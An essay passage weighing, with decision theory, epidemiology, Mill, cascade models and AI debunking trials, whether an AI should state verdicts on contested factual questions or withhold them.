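A person can be cautious without thinking that the millionth mistake is worse than the first. *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak 2017) defends risk-weighted expected utility. In this theory, a gamble's value is the value of its worst outcome, which is guaranteed, plus the weighted value of each possible improvement. Ordinary expected utility weights an improvement by the probability *p* of getting at least that much. Buchak's theory instead uses *r*(*p*), which reflects the person's attitude to risk. A cautious person might use *r*(*p*) = *p*², which gives an 80% chance a weight of only 64%. In Buchak's example, this person turns down a start-up job with an average value of 4.01 for a secure one worth 4, because the start-up's risk-weighted value is only 3.1.

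The same weights can apply to the AI, with each outcome valued by how many users end up right. If the AI states its verdict, there is a 95% chance that all million users end up right and a 5% chance that none do. Squaring 0.95 gives 0.9025, so stating the verdict is as good as having 902,500 users right for certain. Withholding it leaves 800,000 right if 20% of users are mistaken. Stating the verdict is therefore better in a case where squared harm favored withholding it. Withholding is better only if fewer than about 10% of users are mistaken, or if the person choosing is cautious enough to give a 95% chance less than 80% weight.

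How cautious should a developer be on behalf of millions of strangers? Buchak argues that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should use the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. For example, if an acquaintance has hurt a shoulder and heat might either cure the pain or make it intense, we should apply ice, which helps less but is safer.

Withholding is not much like ice, though, so the case for it is weaker than it may seem. A user who knows only that a fifth of users are mistaken has a 20% chance of being wrong without the verdict and a 5% chance with it, so they should want the verdict however cautious they are. Caution on behalf of each user therefore favors stating the verdict, while enough caution about the total number of mistaken users favors withholding it.

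Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, finds a related tension in Buchak's theory of how to distribute benefits across a society. Buchak derives the theory from what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be. Nebel argues that the theory, when extended to uncertain prospects, recommends some choices that go against everyone's rational preferences and some that guarantee a worse distribution. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects Buchak's assumption that people should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. If Weithman is right, this also weakens the case for the verdict in the previous paragraph, because that case treats every user as equally likely to be among the mistaken. People who already hold the true belief can only lose from a verdict, even if they can't know that they are in this group.

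### Withholding does not avoid shared errors

Comparing an AI with independent advisers overstates how independent people's errors would be without AI. The errors of people who think vaccines cause autism, for example, were correlated before any of them asked an AI. Many got the idea, directly or indirectly, from a single 1998 paper that the journal later retracted, and others got it from the same few campaigners.

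This matters even under the squared rule. Suppose a developer sets one policy for many disputed questions, on which an average of 20% of users are mistaken. If the share is exactly 20% on every question, withholding verdicts is better than stating them. If it is 10% on half the questions and 30% on the rest, the two policies are equally good, because widely shared mistakes cause so much of the harm. With a wider spread, stating verdicts is better. A developer who knew how many users were mistaken on each question could do better still by withholding verdicts only where few are.

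An AI also answers many different questions, and its mistakes may partly average out. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, describes a rescue center that can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. A human coordinator who faces this choice once could reasonably choose the certain rescue. But a designer who programs a hundred such choices would save 100 people with the safe policy and an average of 150 with the risky one. The risky policy has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer people than the safe one. Thoma concludes that a designer who considers the total should be neutral about risk in each choice.

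The argument requires the choices to be independent, so for an AI we should count unrelated questions rather than users. A million people who get the same answer about vaccines count as one draw, while a hundred unrelated questions count as a hundred. If 20% of users are mistaken on each of those hundred questions, withholding all the verdicts leaves as many false beliefs in place as 20 wrong verdicts would create. An AI that is right 95% of the time will give five wrong verdicts on average, and its chance of giving 20 or more is about one in ten million.

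If harm grows with the square of the total number of false beliefs, two unrelated questions are enough to reverse the earlier result. Giving verdicts then causes an average of 105 billion units of harm, and withholding them causes 160 billion. This assumes that false beliefs about different questions add to the same harm. If each false belief does its damage separately, adding questions doesn't help, because a correct answer about the minimum wage doesn't help contain a measles outbreak.

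The averaging also fails if one flaw in training causes many mistakes. In the extreme case, the AI is either right about everything or wrong about everything, and answering a hundred questions is no safer than answering one. On these figures, withholding verdicts would be better across a large number of questions only if, given one wrong verdict, any other had at least an 80% chance of being wrong too. Errors about vaccines and the minimum wage seem unlikely to be linked that closely. Such a link is easier to imagine among medical claims that all rest on the same fraudulent studies.

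Two AIs that each served half the users would narrow the spread just as two questions do, but only if they made different mistakes. Leading models, however, often make the same mistakes.

### Measles and the immunity threshold

The earlier example described towns on either side of an immunity threshold. For measles, that threshold is about 93%. Where nobody is immune, one infected person typically infects 12 to 18 others. If that number is 15, the disease dies out once more than 14 in 15 people are immune, because each case then infects fewer than one other person on average. Health officials usually aim for 95% vaccination, partly because the vaccine doesn't protect everyone.

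A standard epidemic model shows what happens on either side of that threshold. If a share *u* of a town is unvaccinated, the fraction *z* of those people who eventually catch measles satisfies *z* = 1 − *e*^(−15*uz*). The table applies this equation to a town of 100,000, assuming that the vaccine works perfectly, nobody has immunity from an earlier infection, and residents mix evenly.

| Unvaccinated residents | Cases in an outbreak | Extra cases per additional unvaccinated resident |
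|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | Very few | |
| 6,000 | Very few | About 0 |
| 8,000 | 2,500 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 5,800 | 1.7 |
| 20,000 | 18,800 | 1.3 |
| 30,000 | 29,600 | 1.1 |

The last column first rises and then falls. One more refusal does almost no damage while the town is well protected. Just past the threshold, it does more damage than one infection, because each unvaccinated person also helps the disease reach others. Where many people are unvaccinated, nearly all of them will catch measles anyway, so one more refusal adds little beyond that person's own case.

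In a town with 4,000 unvaccinated residents, little harm results if an AI's wrong verdict leads 2,000 more people to refuse vaccination, but if it leads 6,000 more to refuse, about 5,800 cases follow. The harm per person persuaded grows with the number persuaded, as it must for the argument from scale to work.

With 20,000 people unvaccinated, the good of correct verdicts grows faster with reach than the harm of wrong ones. Persuading 1,000 people to vaccinate prevents about 1,150 cases, or 1.15 per person persuaded, while persuading 14,000 stops the outbreak altogether and prevents 18,800, or 1.34 per person. A wrong verdict that adds 10,000 refusals causes only about 1.1 cases per refusal, so in this example wider reach strengthens the case for stating the verdict.

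The measles example also gives a crossover that doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of exponent. In the extreme case where every resident acts on the AI's verdict, a wrong verdict leads to nearly the whole town being infected. A 5% chance of that amounts to about 5,000 expected cases. Withholding does more harm than that when more than about 9,500 residents, or 9.5% of the town, are unvaccinated. This crossover is higher than the 5% for harm that simply adds up, but less than half the 22% that the squared rule gives.

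## Theory: irreversible errors and the loss of dissent

The comparisons so far treat a verdict as if it did all its good or harm at once. But beliefs last, and so do the effects of some actions people take because of them. If an AI gives a million people a wrong verdict this year and corrects it next year, some of them may never change their minds. If it instead withheld its verdict for a year, it could tell everyone the truth the first time.

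### The value of waiting

Economists first developed this reasoning for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop a wild area if nobody knows how much people will come to value it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a similar case, a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests.

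Suppose a dam would be worth 60, and the valley it would flood is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing. The valley is worth 50 on average, so a planner who compares averages builds the dam. But suppose the planner can find out what the valley is worth by waiting a year, losing 5 in electricity if the dam is then built. If the valley is worth 100, the planner keeps it, and if it is worth nothing, the planner builds the dam late and gets 55. Waiting is therefore worth 77.5 on average, which is 17.5 more than building now.

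This gain is the *option value* of waiting. It doesn't depend on risk aversion, since the planner only compares averages. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, an irreversible step, and an opportunity to gather new information. Waiting would only lose 5 if the planner learned nothing new in a year. And if the dam could be removed at no cost, the planner could build it without waiting to learn more.

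The argument for waiting is solid for an all-or-nothing choice like this one, but weaker when people can choose how much risk to take. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied people who consume something that may be toxic while scientists are still investigating it. The prospect of better science is a reason to cut down now, since the damage may be permanent, but also a reason to be less cautious, since people will be able to adjust once they know more. The first reason outweighs the second only if people's "prudence", roughly how much they set aside when the future is uncertain, is more than twice their aversion to risk. The researchers call this condition restrictive but plausible. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognized, though it fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for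 benefits later.

An AI's verdict is easier to undo than a dam, because a developer can change the answer for every user overnight. But the developer can't undo the beliefs users have already formed or the decisions they have already made.

### How lasting errors raise the required accuracy

The expected-value model needs only one change to include irreversible errors. Suppose the truth about a claim comes out after one period, say a year. A share *r* of the people the AI misled stay misled, while everyone who was wrong for another reason learns the truth. Another *T* periods follow, and each period of false belief does the same harm *H*.

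A person the AI misleads suffers *H* in the first period and an average of *rTH* afterward, so the harm of a wrong verdict is *H*(1 + *rT*). A correct verdict still does good *B*, because it only brings people the truth one period early. Stating the verdict beats withholding it when

*q* > *bH*(1 + *rT*) / (*bH*(1 + *rT*) + (1 − *b*)*B*)

With a baseline accuracy *b* of 75% and *H* equal to *B*, the AI needs to be right 75% of the time if errors last only one period. If a fifth of the people it misleads stay misled for five more periods, the total harm doubles and the threshold rises to about 86%. The table shows other cases with the same *b*, *B* and *H*.

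| Share who stay misled | Threshold over 5 more periods | Over 20 more periods | Over 50 more periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 86% | 91% |
| 20% | 86% | 94% | 97% |
| 50% | 91% | 97% | 99% |

These increases are large enough that they could well determine whether an AI does net good on a question like the minimum wage. They are unlikely to on vaccines and autism, where an AI that is 99% likely to be right would still do net good unless lasting error multiplied the harm by more than 33. If a fifth of the people misled never recover, reaching that multiple would take 160 periods.

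The number of users cancels here too, so persistence is a reason for every adviser, including a family doctor, to be careful.

### When false beliefs last on both sides

The multiplier applies only to harm because of one generous assumption, that people who were mistaken without the AI's help all learn the truth as soon as it comes out. Many people still think that vaccines cause autism, decades after the first large studies found no link. If a share *s* of these people stay mistaken, a correct verdict now saves them from *sT* further periods of error, and its good is *B*(1 + *sT*). The AI's odds of being right must then exceed

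[*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [*H*(1 + *rT*)] / [*B*(1 + *sT*)]

If *r* and *s* are equal, the multipliers cancel and the threshold in the example falls back to 75%.

Suppose 20% of people adopt whatever the AI tells them. If it gives a wrong verdict and later corrects it, 80% of the people it misled stay wrong. If it instead withholds its verdict and tells everyone the truth a year later, 80% of the people who were already mistaken stay wrong too. Irreversibility therefore favors withholding only if a correction works less well on people the AI has misled than a first verdict works on other mistaken people. Even if it works half as well, so that 90% of the misled stay wrong, the threshold over five more periods rises only from 75% to 77%.

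Such a gap may exist. People who have just watched an AI reverse itself might reasonably trust it less, and psychologists find that retracted claims often keep influencing people's reasoning. But someone who has believed a claim for ten years, and has friends who believe it, may be harder to correct than someone who got it from a chatbot last week.

The argument also depends on later evidence arriving. If none does, people who are wrong stay wrong however they formed their view, and an AI that waits a year faces the same question with the same evidence. Most of the learning about vaccines and autism has already happened. Waiting makes more sense when a large trial of a new drug will report next month and patients can safely stay on the old one in the meantime.

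Delay can also cause irreversible harm. According to the OECD's guidance, policy costs and streams of benefits may both be irreversible. A parent who hears that the matter is uncertain may put off a measles vaccination, and the child may catch measles that year and die or go deaf. In the formula, this loss belongs in *s* along with lasting beliefs, because it is permanent and an earlier correct verdict would have prevented it. Wrong verdicts also cause permanent losses. Doctors once told parents to lay babies face down to sleep, and infants died as a result before the advice changed.

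### Mill on contradiction

All this assumes that the truth comes out after one period. Someone has to find the mistake first, and people who believe a verdict have little reason to look for errors in it. If an AI persuaded nearly everyone, its errors might last longer because few people would be left to notice them.

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defense of dissent in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that an opinion the majority wants to silence may be true, and that people who suppress it assume they cannot be wrong. Even if the opinion is mostly false, it may contain part of the truth that the accepted view leaves out. Mill thought we are entitled to act on our opinions as if they were true only because other people are free to contradict them and have failed to prove them wrong.

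Mill then argued that contradiction is valuable even when the accepted opinion is entirely true. People who never have to defend a belief forget the reasons for it and hold it as a prejudice. They may eventually forget what it means, and it becomes a "dead dogma". A parent who believes that vaccines don't cause autism only because an AI said so is right, but has no answer for a friend who mentions a child who showed the first signs of autism soon after a vaccination. The parent could answer if they knew that the first signs often appear at about the age when children get the vaccine, and that unvaccinated children develop autism at the same rate.

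Mill was arguing against laws and social pressure that stop people from speaking. An AI that states a verdict silences nobody, so his argument doesn't count directly against verdicts. Mill also expected the number of undisputed truths to grow as knowledge improved. He welcomed this, but regretted that people would lose the practice they get from arguing. *On Liberty* proposes that teachers find a substitute, such as putting the strongest objections to their students as an opponent would, and doesn't suggest that they withhold the truth.

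How much dissent an AI would remove depends on how many people adopt its verdicts. Imagine a country of a million people who all use one AI. The AI gives a wrong verdict on a question where 750,000 of them hold the true belief. Suppose each person who still holds the true belief has a one-in-100,000 chance per year of finding and exposing the AI's mistake. If 20% of people adopt the verdict, 600,000 dissenters remain, and the chance that at least one of them exposes the mistake within a year is 99.8%, almost the same as with 750,000. If 90% adopt it, the chance is 53%. If 99% adopt it, only 7,500 dissenters remain, the chance is 7%, and the average wait is about 14 years.

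This could make premise 4 of the argument from scale true. As an AI's verdict spreads through a society, each mistake lasts longer, so harm grows faster than the number of people misled. But the effect is slight until the AI has persuaded most of the population, as it is when harm grows with the square of the number of people mistaken.

The weakness in this reply is that the people who find mistakes are not a random sample of the population. A few hundred epidemiologists matter more to what we know about vaccines than millions of parents do. If those few hundred took their opinions from an AI, or used one to decide what to study, an error could survive even if many other people dissented.

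### How a cascade hides what people know

People can also suppress useful dissent unintentionally by sensibly following one another. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines an *informational cascade* as a situation in which a person's best choice, after seeing what others did, is to follow them regardless of the person's own information.

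Suppose parents decide one after another whether to give their children a new vaccine that is in fact safe. Each parent has a private hint, such as a remark from a nurse, that is right 75% of the time. Each can also see what earlier parents chose, but not why.

1. Ann's hint is that the vaccine is dangerous, so Ann refuses it.
2. Bob's hint is also that it is dangerous, so Bob refuses too.
3. Carol's hint is that it is safe. But Carol has seen two refusals, which together outweigh one hint, and refuses.
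4. Dan also has a hint that it is safe. Dan knows that Carol would have refused with either hint, so Carol's choice adds nothing, and Dan faces the same two refusals and makes the same decision.

Every later parent also refuses, even if all of them have hints that the vaccine is safe, and each is reasoning correctly. In the original model, where people toss a coin if their evidence is evenly balanced, the group ends up in the wrong cascade 19% of the time with hints this good. If the first hundred parents had told one another their hints, they would almost never have been wrong.

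A well-informed leader can make this worse. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch prove that if the best-informed person chooses first, everyone else follows. They also show that later people can be better off when the first person is slightly less well informed than they are, because the second person then chooses independently and reveals new information.

An AI could act as the leader. If it is right 76% of the time and each parent's hint is right 75% of the time, every parent does best to follow the AI, so the whole group is right 76% of the time. Without the AI, the group would have settled on the right choice 81% of the time. A developer should therefore compare the AI's accuracy with the accuracy users would reach by learning from one another, which may be considerably higher than what each would reach alone.

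The same theory gives a reason to state verdicts once a cascade is under way. A cascade that millions of people have joined still rests on the information of the first few, so a small amount of new public information can break it. If each person's hint is right 75% of the time and each public announcement is no more reliable than one hint, the chance that the thousandth person is in the correct cascade rises from 81% with no announcements to 86% with an average of one along the way, and to 98% with an average of ten.

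An announcement based on weak evidence can do harm if it comes before anyone has chosen, because it may start a cascade. The 1992 paper gives the example of oat bran, which became a health fad after early reports that it lowered cholesterol, fell out of favor after a contradictory study, and later looked moderately effective after all. Strong evidence, such as the proof that smoking is dangerous, is likely to benefit everyone whenever it comes out. On these grounds, an AI should be more hesitant to judge a new claim with thin evidence than an old myth that people repeat because others do.

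Whether cascades form depends on what people can see of one another's thinking. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews three decades of later work. If people can see one another's evidence as well as their choices, the group eventually learns the truth. It can also learn the truth if people express fine shades of belief instead of choosing yes or no, because even a small piece of private information is then visible in what they do. And it learns the truth if some people occasionally receive extremely strong evidence, such as the results of a very large trial. An AI that says "85% likely, and here are the studies" therefore gives a group more to learn from than one that says only "yes".

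### Researchers who settle too early

When people have to act in order to learn, sharing evidence can lead all of them to abandon the better option. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman 2007) describes four medical researchers who put the chance that a new treatment beats the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two optimists test it. The new treatment is better, but both get unlucky results that count slightly against it. When all four see these results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. None of them now thinks the treatment is worth testing, so no more evidence arrives and they never discover that it is better.

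If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about the other's bad result, that researcher's estimate would have been 56%, and the tests would have continued. Zollman ran 10,000 simulations for each of several networks of researchers and found the same pattern. Groups in which everyone saw everyone's results agreed fastest but were the most likely to settle on the worse treatment. Groups in which each researcher heard from only two neighbors were slower and more reliable.

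An AI that everyone consults resembles the "royal family" in earlier work by the economists Bala and Goyal, a few people whom everyone can see. In an infinitely long line of people who otherwise watch only their neighbors, adding a royal family makes it possible for everyone to settle on the wrong answer. But Zollman's smaller groups did better with one such central figure than when everyone could see everyone else. The harm seems to come from how much information people share rather than from having a central figure.

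*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with a wider range of settings and found that less communication helps in only a small part of that range. Zollman's two treatments succeeded 50% and 50.1% of the time, which makes them extremely hard to tell apart. With ten researchers who each run 1,000 trials per round, the benefit is below two percentage points if the better treatment works 51% of the time, and vanishes at 52.5%. It also shrinks as groups grow. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, full communication led to the right answer 99.1% of the time, in an average of 20 rounds. Hearing only from neighbors raised accuracy to 100% but took an average of 1,977 rounds.

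So limited communication helps when few people are investigating, data are scarce and the options are nearly equal. Some evidence from experiments with real people supports this. Rosenstock and colleagues accept Zollman's broader point that a community needs a diversity of opinion for a while, but they suggest better ways to preserve that diversity than hiding results. Some researchers can stay stubborn or keep exploring, and a field can demand more data before it abandons an idea.

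The danger in Zollman's model also depends on people's beliefs stopping them from gathering more evidence. Researchers who think a treatment is useless stop testing it. But people who think vaccines are safe keep vaccinating their children, and health records keep showing how many of those children develop autism. If an AI wrongly judged vaccines safe, people who believed it would still produce the data that could correct the error. A verdict that an unproven drug does not work is riskier, because it might end the drug's trials.

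### Verdicts that invite an answer

Mill's advice to teachers suggests how an AI could state a verdict without weakening dissent. It could say that vaccines do not cause autism, describe the main studies, give the best argument on the other side, and explain what finding would change the conclusion. A reader who spots a weakness in one of the studies then knows where to challenge the verdict.

A definite answer with its evidence attached might produce more useful dissent than withholding one does, because readers can test it for flaws, which they can't do with "People disagree about this." If a million people read the answer and only one in 10,000 checks the reasoning, a hundred people will have checked it.

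Mill would have had a reservation, since he insists in *On Liberty* that people should hear objections from those who believe them, not only from teachers who go on to refute them. An AI that is wrong about a question may also be wrong about which objection is best. And many readers will read only the first sentence of the answer, so it will affect them in the same way as a verdict given without objections.

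### An AI that learns from its own users

A cascade ends when independent information arrives. If an AI learns its answers from the people it advises, its verdicts may look like independent information when they only repeat what those people already believe. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this loop will eventually lead people to converge on false beliefs that are hard to change.

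In the model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate a number. Each person keeps making independent measurements. The AI collects everyone's current beliefs, combines them and reports the result. People then treat the report as new evidence, although it partly consists of what they told the AI earlier, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then collects these more confident beliefs and reports them again.

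Let *λ*₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and *λ*₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. One unit of evidence from one person reaches the AI as *λ*₁ units and returns to each person as *λ*₁*λ*₂ units. With *N* participants including the AI, the total amount returned is (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ units. If this is less than 1, the amount returned shrinks with each round, and new measurements eventually correct early errors. If it is more than 1, the amount grows with each round, early errors outweigh everything that comes later, and the group never reaches the true value.

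This model is unusually favorable to the argument from scale because *N* does not cancel. With 100 people and one AI, weights just above 0.1 in each direction are enough for lock-in, and with a million people the weights need only be just above 0.001.

But that result assumes that *λ*₁ stays the same as the audience grows, so the AI becomes more confident as more people repeat the same thing. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group gets larger. Suppose the AI does the same and gives all its users together the weight of one person. Then *λ*₁ is 1/(*N* − 1) and the total echo is just *λ*₂, so lock-in again doesn't depend on the number of users and occurs only if people trust the AI more than themselves.

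In this model, any estimate that isn't exactly right also counts as a "false belief". If many people's early measurements err independently, their average will be close to the truth, and the group may lock in an error too small to matter. Lock-in is worrying when early information is scarce or people share a bias.

The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, each playing a person with an opinion from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. Another copy played an authority that summarized all their opinions and reported the summary back to them. On all four topics, the simulated people's opinions ended up clustered near one end of the range. The topics were largely questions of value, such as whether population decline is good for the young and whether a Supreme Court ruling on campaign money was the worst thing to happen to American politics,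 and the simulation introduced no new evidence.

Simulated people may not change their beliefs the way real people do. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, compared six language models with 391 people in Britain who had read Reddit comments on three topics. All six models failed to reproduce people's initial opinions, and they changed their opinions more often than people did, though by less each time. Pohl and colleagues conclude that such simulations are unreliable unless they start from realistic opinions. The lock-in simulation started from real opinions, so part of this criticism does not apply to it. But *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found that people changed their beliefs less overall than models did, so a real population would probably converge more slowly, if at all.

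Qiu and colleagues analyzed about 838,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT models. The conversations came from 167,000 people over a year, and the researchers measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were. The trend in variety turned downward at each of the three model updates they could study. When they tracked the most active users individually, all six measures also pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. Over the whole year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. The researchers call this early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred.

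Opinion can become more accurate as it becomes less varied. This would happen if an AI persuaded everyone who thinks that vaccines cause autism that they were wrong. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) reports that groups of language models that started mostly wrong locked into the wrong answer, while those that started mostly right converged on the truth. A correct minority lost at least 71% of the time, and groups of 24 did no better than groups of 6. Groups that include people may behave differently. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment on rewriting stories in which AI-only groups lost diversity, while groups that included people balanced creativity and diversity better. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) calls the long-run effects of the loop on human behavior "genuinely unknown".

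If the loop is a real danger, the most direct remedy is to change where the AI gets its beliefs. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes a way to train models to track where evidence came from, so that they don't count the same evidence as new when another speaker repeats it. In a simulation, this reduced the amplification. In the lock-in model, an AI that drew its view of vaccines from medical studies and gave no weight to its users' opinions would have a *λ*₁ of zero, and no feedback could build up however many people it advised.

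The feedback loop can continue even if an AI withholds its verdict. An AI that instead lists opinions in proportion to how many people hold them still reports its users' beliefs back to them, much as the authority in the simulation did.

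## Trials in which AI corrects conspiracy and vaccine beliefs

The examples so far have mostly assumed that a fifth of users adopt an AI's verdict. If the true share were close to zero, wrong verdicts would do little harm and correct ones little good, so the symmetry objection would be right but unimportant. Until recently, many psychologists would have expected a very low share for beliefs such as that vaccines cause autism. A common view holds that conspiracy theories satisfy needs, such as the wish to feel in control or unique, so people keep believing them whatever the evidence.

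### The 2024 conspiracy trial

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that the counterevidence believers had heard was not good enough to persuade them. Committed believers often know a lot about their theory, and different believers rely on different evidence, so a general rebuttal tends to miss whatever convinced them. An AI can respond to each person's reasons.

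The researchers recruited Americans online and asked them to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, along with their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's most capable models, condensed each answer into a sentence, and participants rated their confidence that the sentence was true from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). The 2,190 people who counted as believers then talked with the same model for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. They all knew they were talking to an AI. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers gave the model each person's reasons and rating and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" them that the theory was wrong. Researchers call this kind of persuasion *debunking*. A control group instead talked with the model about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether dogs are better than cats.

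In the two main experiments, debunking lowered belief by 16.8 and 12.3 points more than unrelated chats did. Belief fell by about 20% in the debunking groups and by 1% to 3% in the control groups. In the first experiment, 27% of the debunking group ended with belief below 50, meaning they thought their theory more likely false than true, compared with 2% of the control group. This difference of 25 percentage points is the closest the trial has to an adoption rate, and it is slightly above the 20% in the earlier examples.

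These effects are large. Researchers often compare studies that use different scales by dividing each effect by the standard deviation of people's ratings. On that measure, the effect in the first experiment was 1.15, while earlier attempts to reduce conspiracy beliefs averaged 0.16. But many of those attempts had a different aim, such as making people more resistant to conspiracy theories in general.

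The effect also lasted. Participants' beliefs in the first experiment did not change significantly between the end of the conversation and follow-ups 10 days and two months later. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

Debunking one theory slightly weakened belief in others. In the first experiment, participants rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories. Belief in the theories they had not discussed fell by an average of 3.1 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.6 points in the group that had the unrelated chats. Two months later, the debunking group's belief was still 2.5 points lower than at the start. In the second experiment, the debunking group was also more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory.

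The people most attached to their theories changed less. Among those who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, the effect was 5.8 points, with a margin of error from almost zero to 11 points. The effect was larger among people who had more trust in AI and public institutions.

In this trial, a professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims from a sample of conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. About 1% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments. Their belief did not fall, although the AI had the same instructions to talk them out of it. This result is encouraging, but it rests on about two dozen people and has a very large margin of error.

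These figures come from the 2024 version of the paper, and some may have changed since. The trial's public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, gained correction files in September 2026, and its summary now gives 2,044 believers in the primary analyses. Several later trials have repeated the main finding, so it doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

### Evidence or conversation?

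In a follow-up, *Just the facts* (2025), the same three researchers varied the AI's instructions to test whether a patient, polite conversation could change minds without evidence. According to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), the conversations worked when the AI offered counterevidence and alternative explanations that addressed the person's own arguments, but the effect disappeared when it had to persuade without counterevidence.

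This supports the earlier suggestion that people may adopt correct verdicts more readily than wrong ones, which would lower the accuracy an AI needs to do more good than harm. But an AI can also select or invent evidence, and *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes experiments in which an AI argued for conspiracy theories instead of against them.

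In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues cite another follow-up in which participants thought they were talking to a human expert. Debunking still worked, so its success does not seem to depend on people seeing the AI as a neutral machine. A patient, well-informed person could presumably do the same, but could not reach a million people a week.

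Rabb and colleagues' own trial, in January 2025, dealt with beliefs rooted in centuries of prejudice. The participants were 1,224 American adults who thought that at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories was probably true. One group discussed the theory with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to debunk it, and another talked with the model about working from home. A third group also talked with it about working from home, then read a short message stating that an AI had evaluated their belief and concluded that it was a conspiracy theory, and that such theories are dangerous.

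In this trial, the debunking conversation, which included evidence, lowered confidence by 13.1 points more than the unrelated chat, and by 9.3 points more than the chat with the message. The message, which gave only the AI's verdict, therefore lowered confidence by about 4 points, less than a third of the conversation's effect.

One reason is probably that believers have such different grounds for believing. Among the participants, 112 defended a version of the "Great Replacement" theory, according to which Jewish groups are deliberately changing the American population. Of the claims they made to support it, 60% came from only one person each, so no leaflet could address them all.

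About a month later, 896 of the participants answered again. In the debunking group, average confidence had fallen from 82 before the conversation to 67 after it, then risen to 70 by the follow-up. Most of that drop lasted, but the researchers estimate that only 49% of the original effect remained, largely because confidence in the control group had also fallen. The change was also partial, since someone who puts a theory at 67 still believes it, though with more doubt than before.

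### Election fraud and breaking news

Debunking had much less effect on a belief at the center of an election campaign. *Dialogues on Democracy*, by Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, reports two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Both took place before the 2024 election, in which Donald Trump was running again.

In the second experiment, a conversation tailored to each person's claims took 2.8 points more off their belief that fraud had changed the result than a chat about cats and dogs did. An AI instructed to tell people they were wrong without using facts or reasoning lowered that belief by 3.3 points, so the evidence added nothing on this question. Evidence did help with the claims people had made in their own words. The tailored conversation reduced confidence in those by 3.1 points, while the AI without facts had no effect.

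Other analyses in the supplementary materials give somewhat larger effects, but all are well below the 10.6 points in the 2024 trial for theories about fraud in the same election. The campaign may explain the difference, since giving up the belief meant conceding something to the other side shortly before a vote. However, the researchers found that the people who believed most strongly in fraud changed the most.

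An AI has even less to work with right after an event, when investigators have released little and the AI's training data contain nothing about it. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments under these conditions in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. The first took place days after the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024, with 472 people who suspected a conspiracy. The second took place in the week after the activist Charlie Kirk's assassination in September 2025, with 1,042 people. Some participants had a debunking conversation with a Google Gemini model, some talked about cats and dogs, and some read a list of 15 facts about the event with sources.

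In both experiments, debunking lowered belief by about 7 points more than the unrelated chat did. It also lowered belief more than the list of facts did, by 5.6 points for the Trump shooting and 6.5 for Kirk's killing. When very little was known about the gunman who shot at Trump, the AI used less evidence than it did against older theories. It more often advised people to wait for information, asked them questions or pointed them to reliable sources.

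Whether these count as correct verdicts is debatable. A few days after the Trump shooting, the public could not be certain that the gunman had acted alone. Much of the AI's argument was that there was no evidence of a plot, which was accurate. But the AI had instructions to persuade people that there was no conspiracy, and would have had them even if there had been one. Costello and colleagues write that they hope debunking would fail against a real conspiracy, at least once evidence of it was available, but nobody has tested this on an unfolding event.

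The second experiment also produced a small example of a correlated error. In 34 conversations, the AI wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered, presumably because its training had ended before his death. If a million people had asked about the killing that week, thousands could have been given the same false answer. But this kind of error is easy to predict, and developers can prevent many cases by letting the AI search the news or having it withhold verdicts on very recent events.

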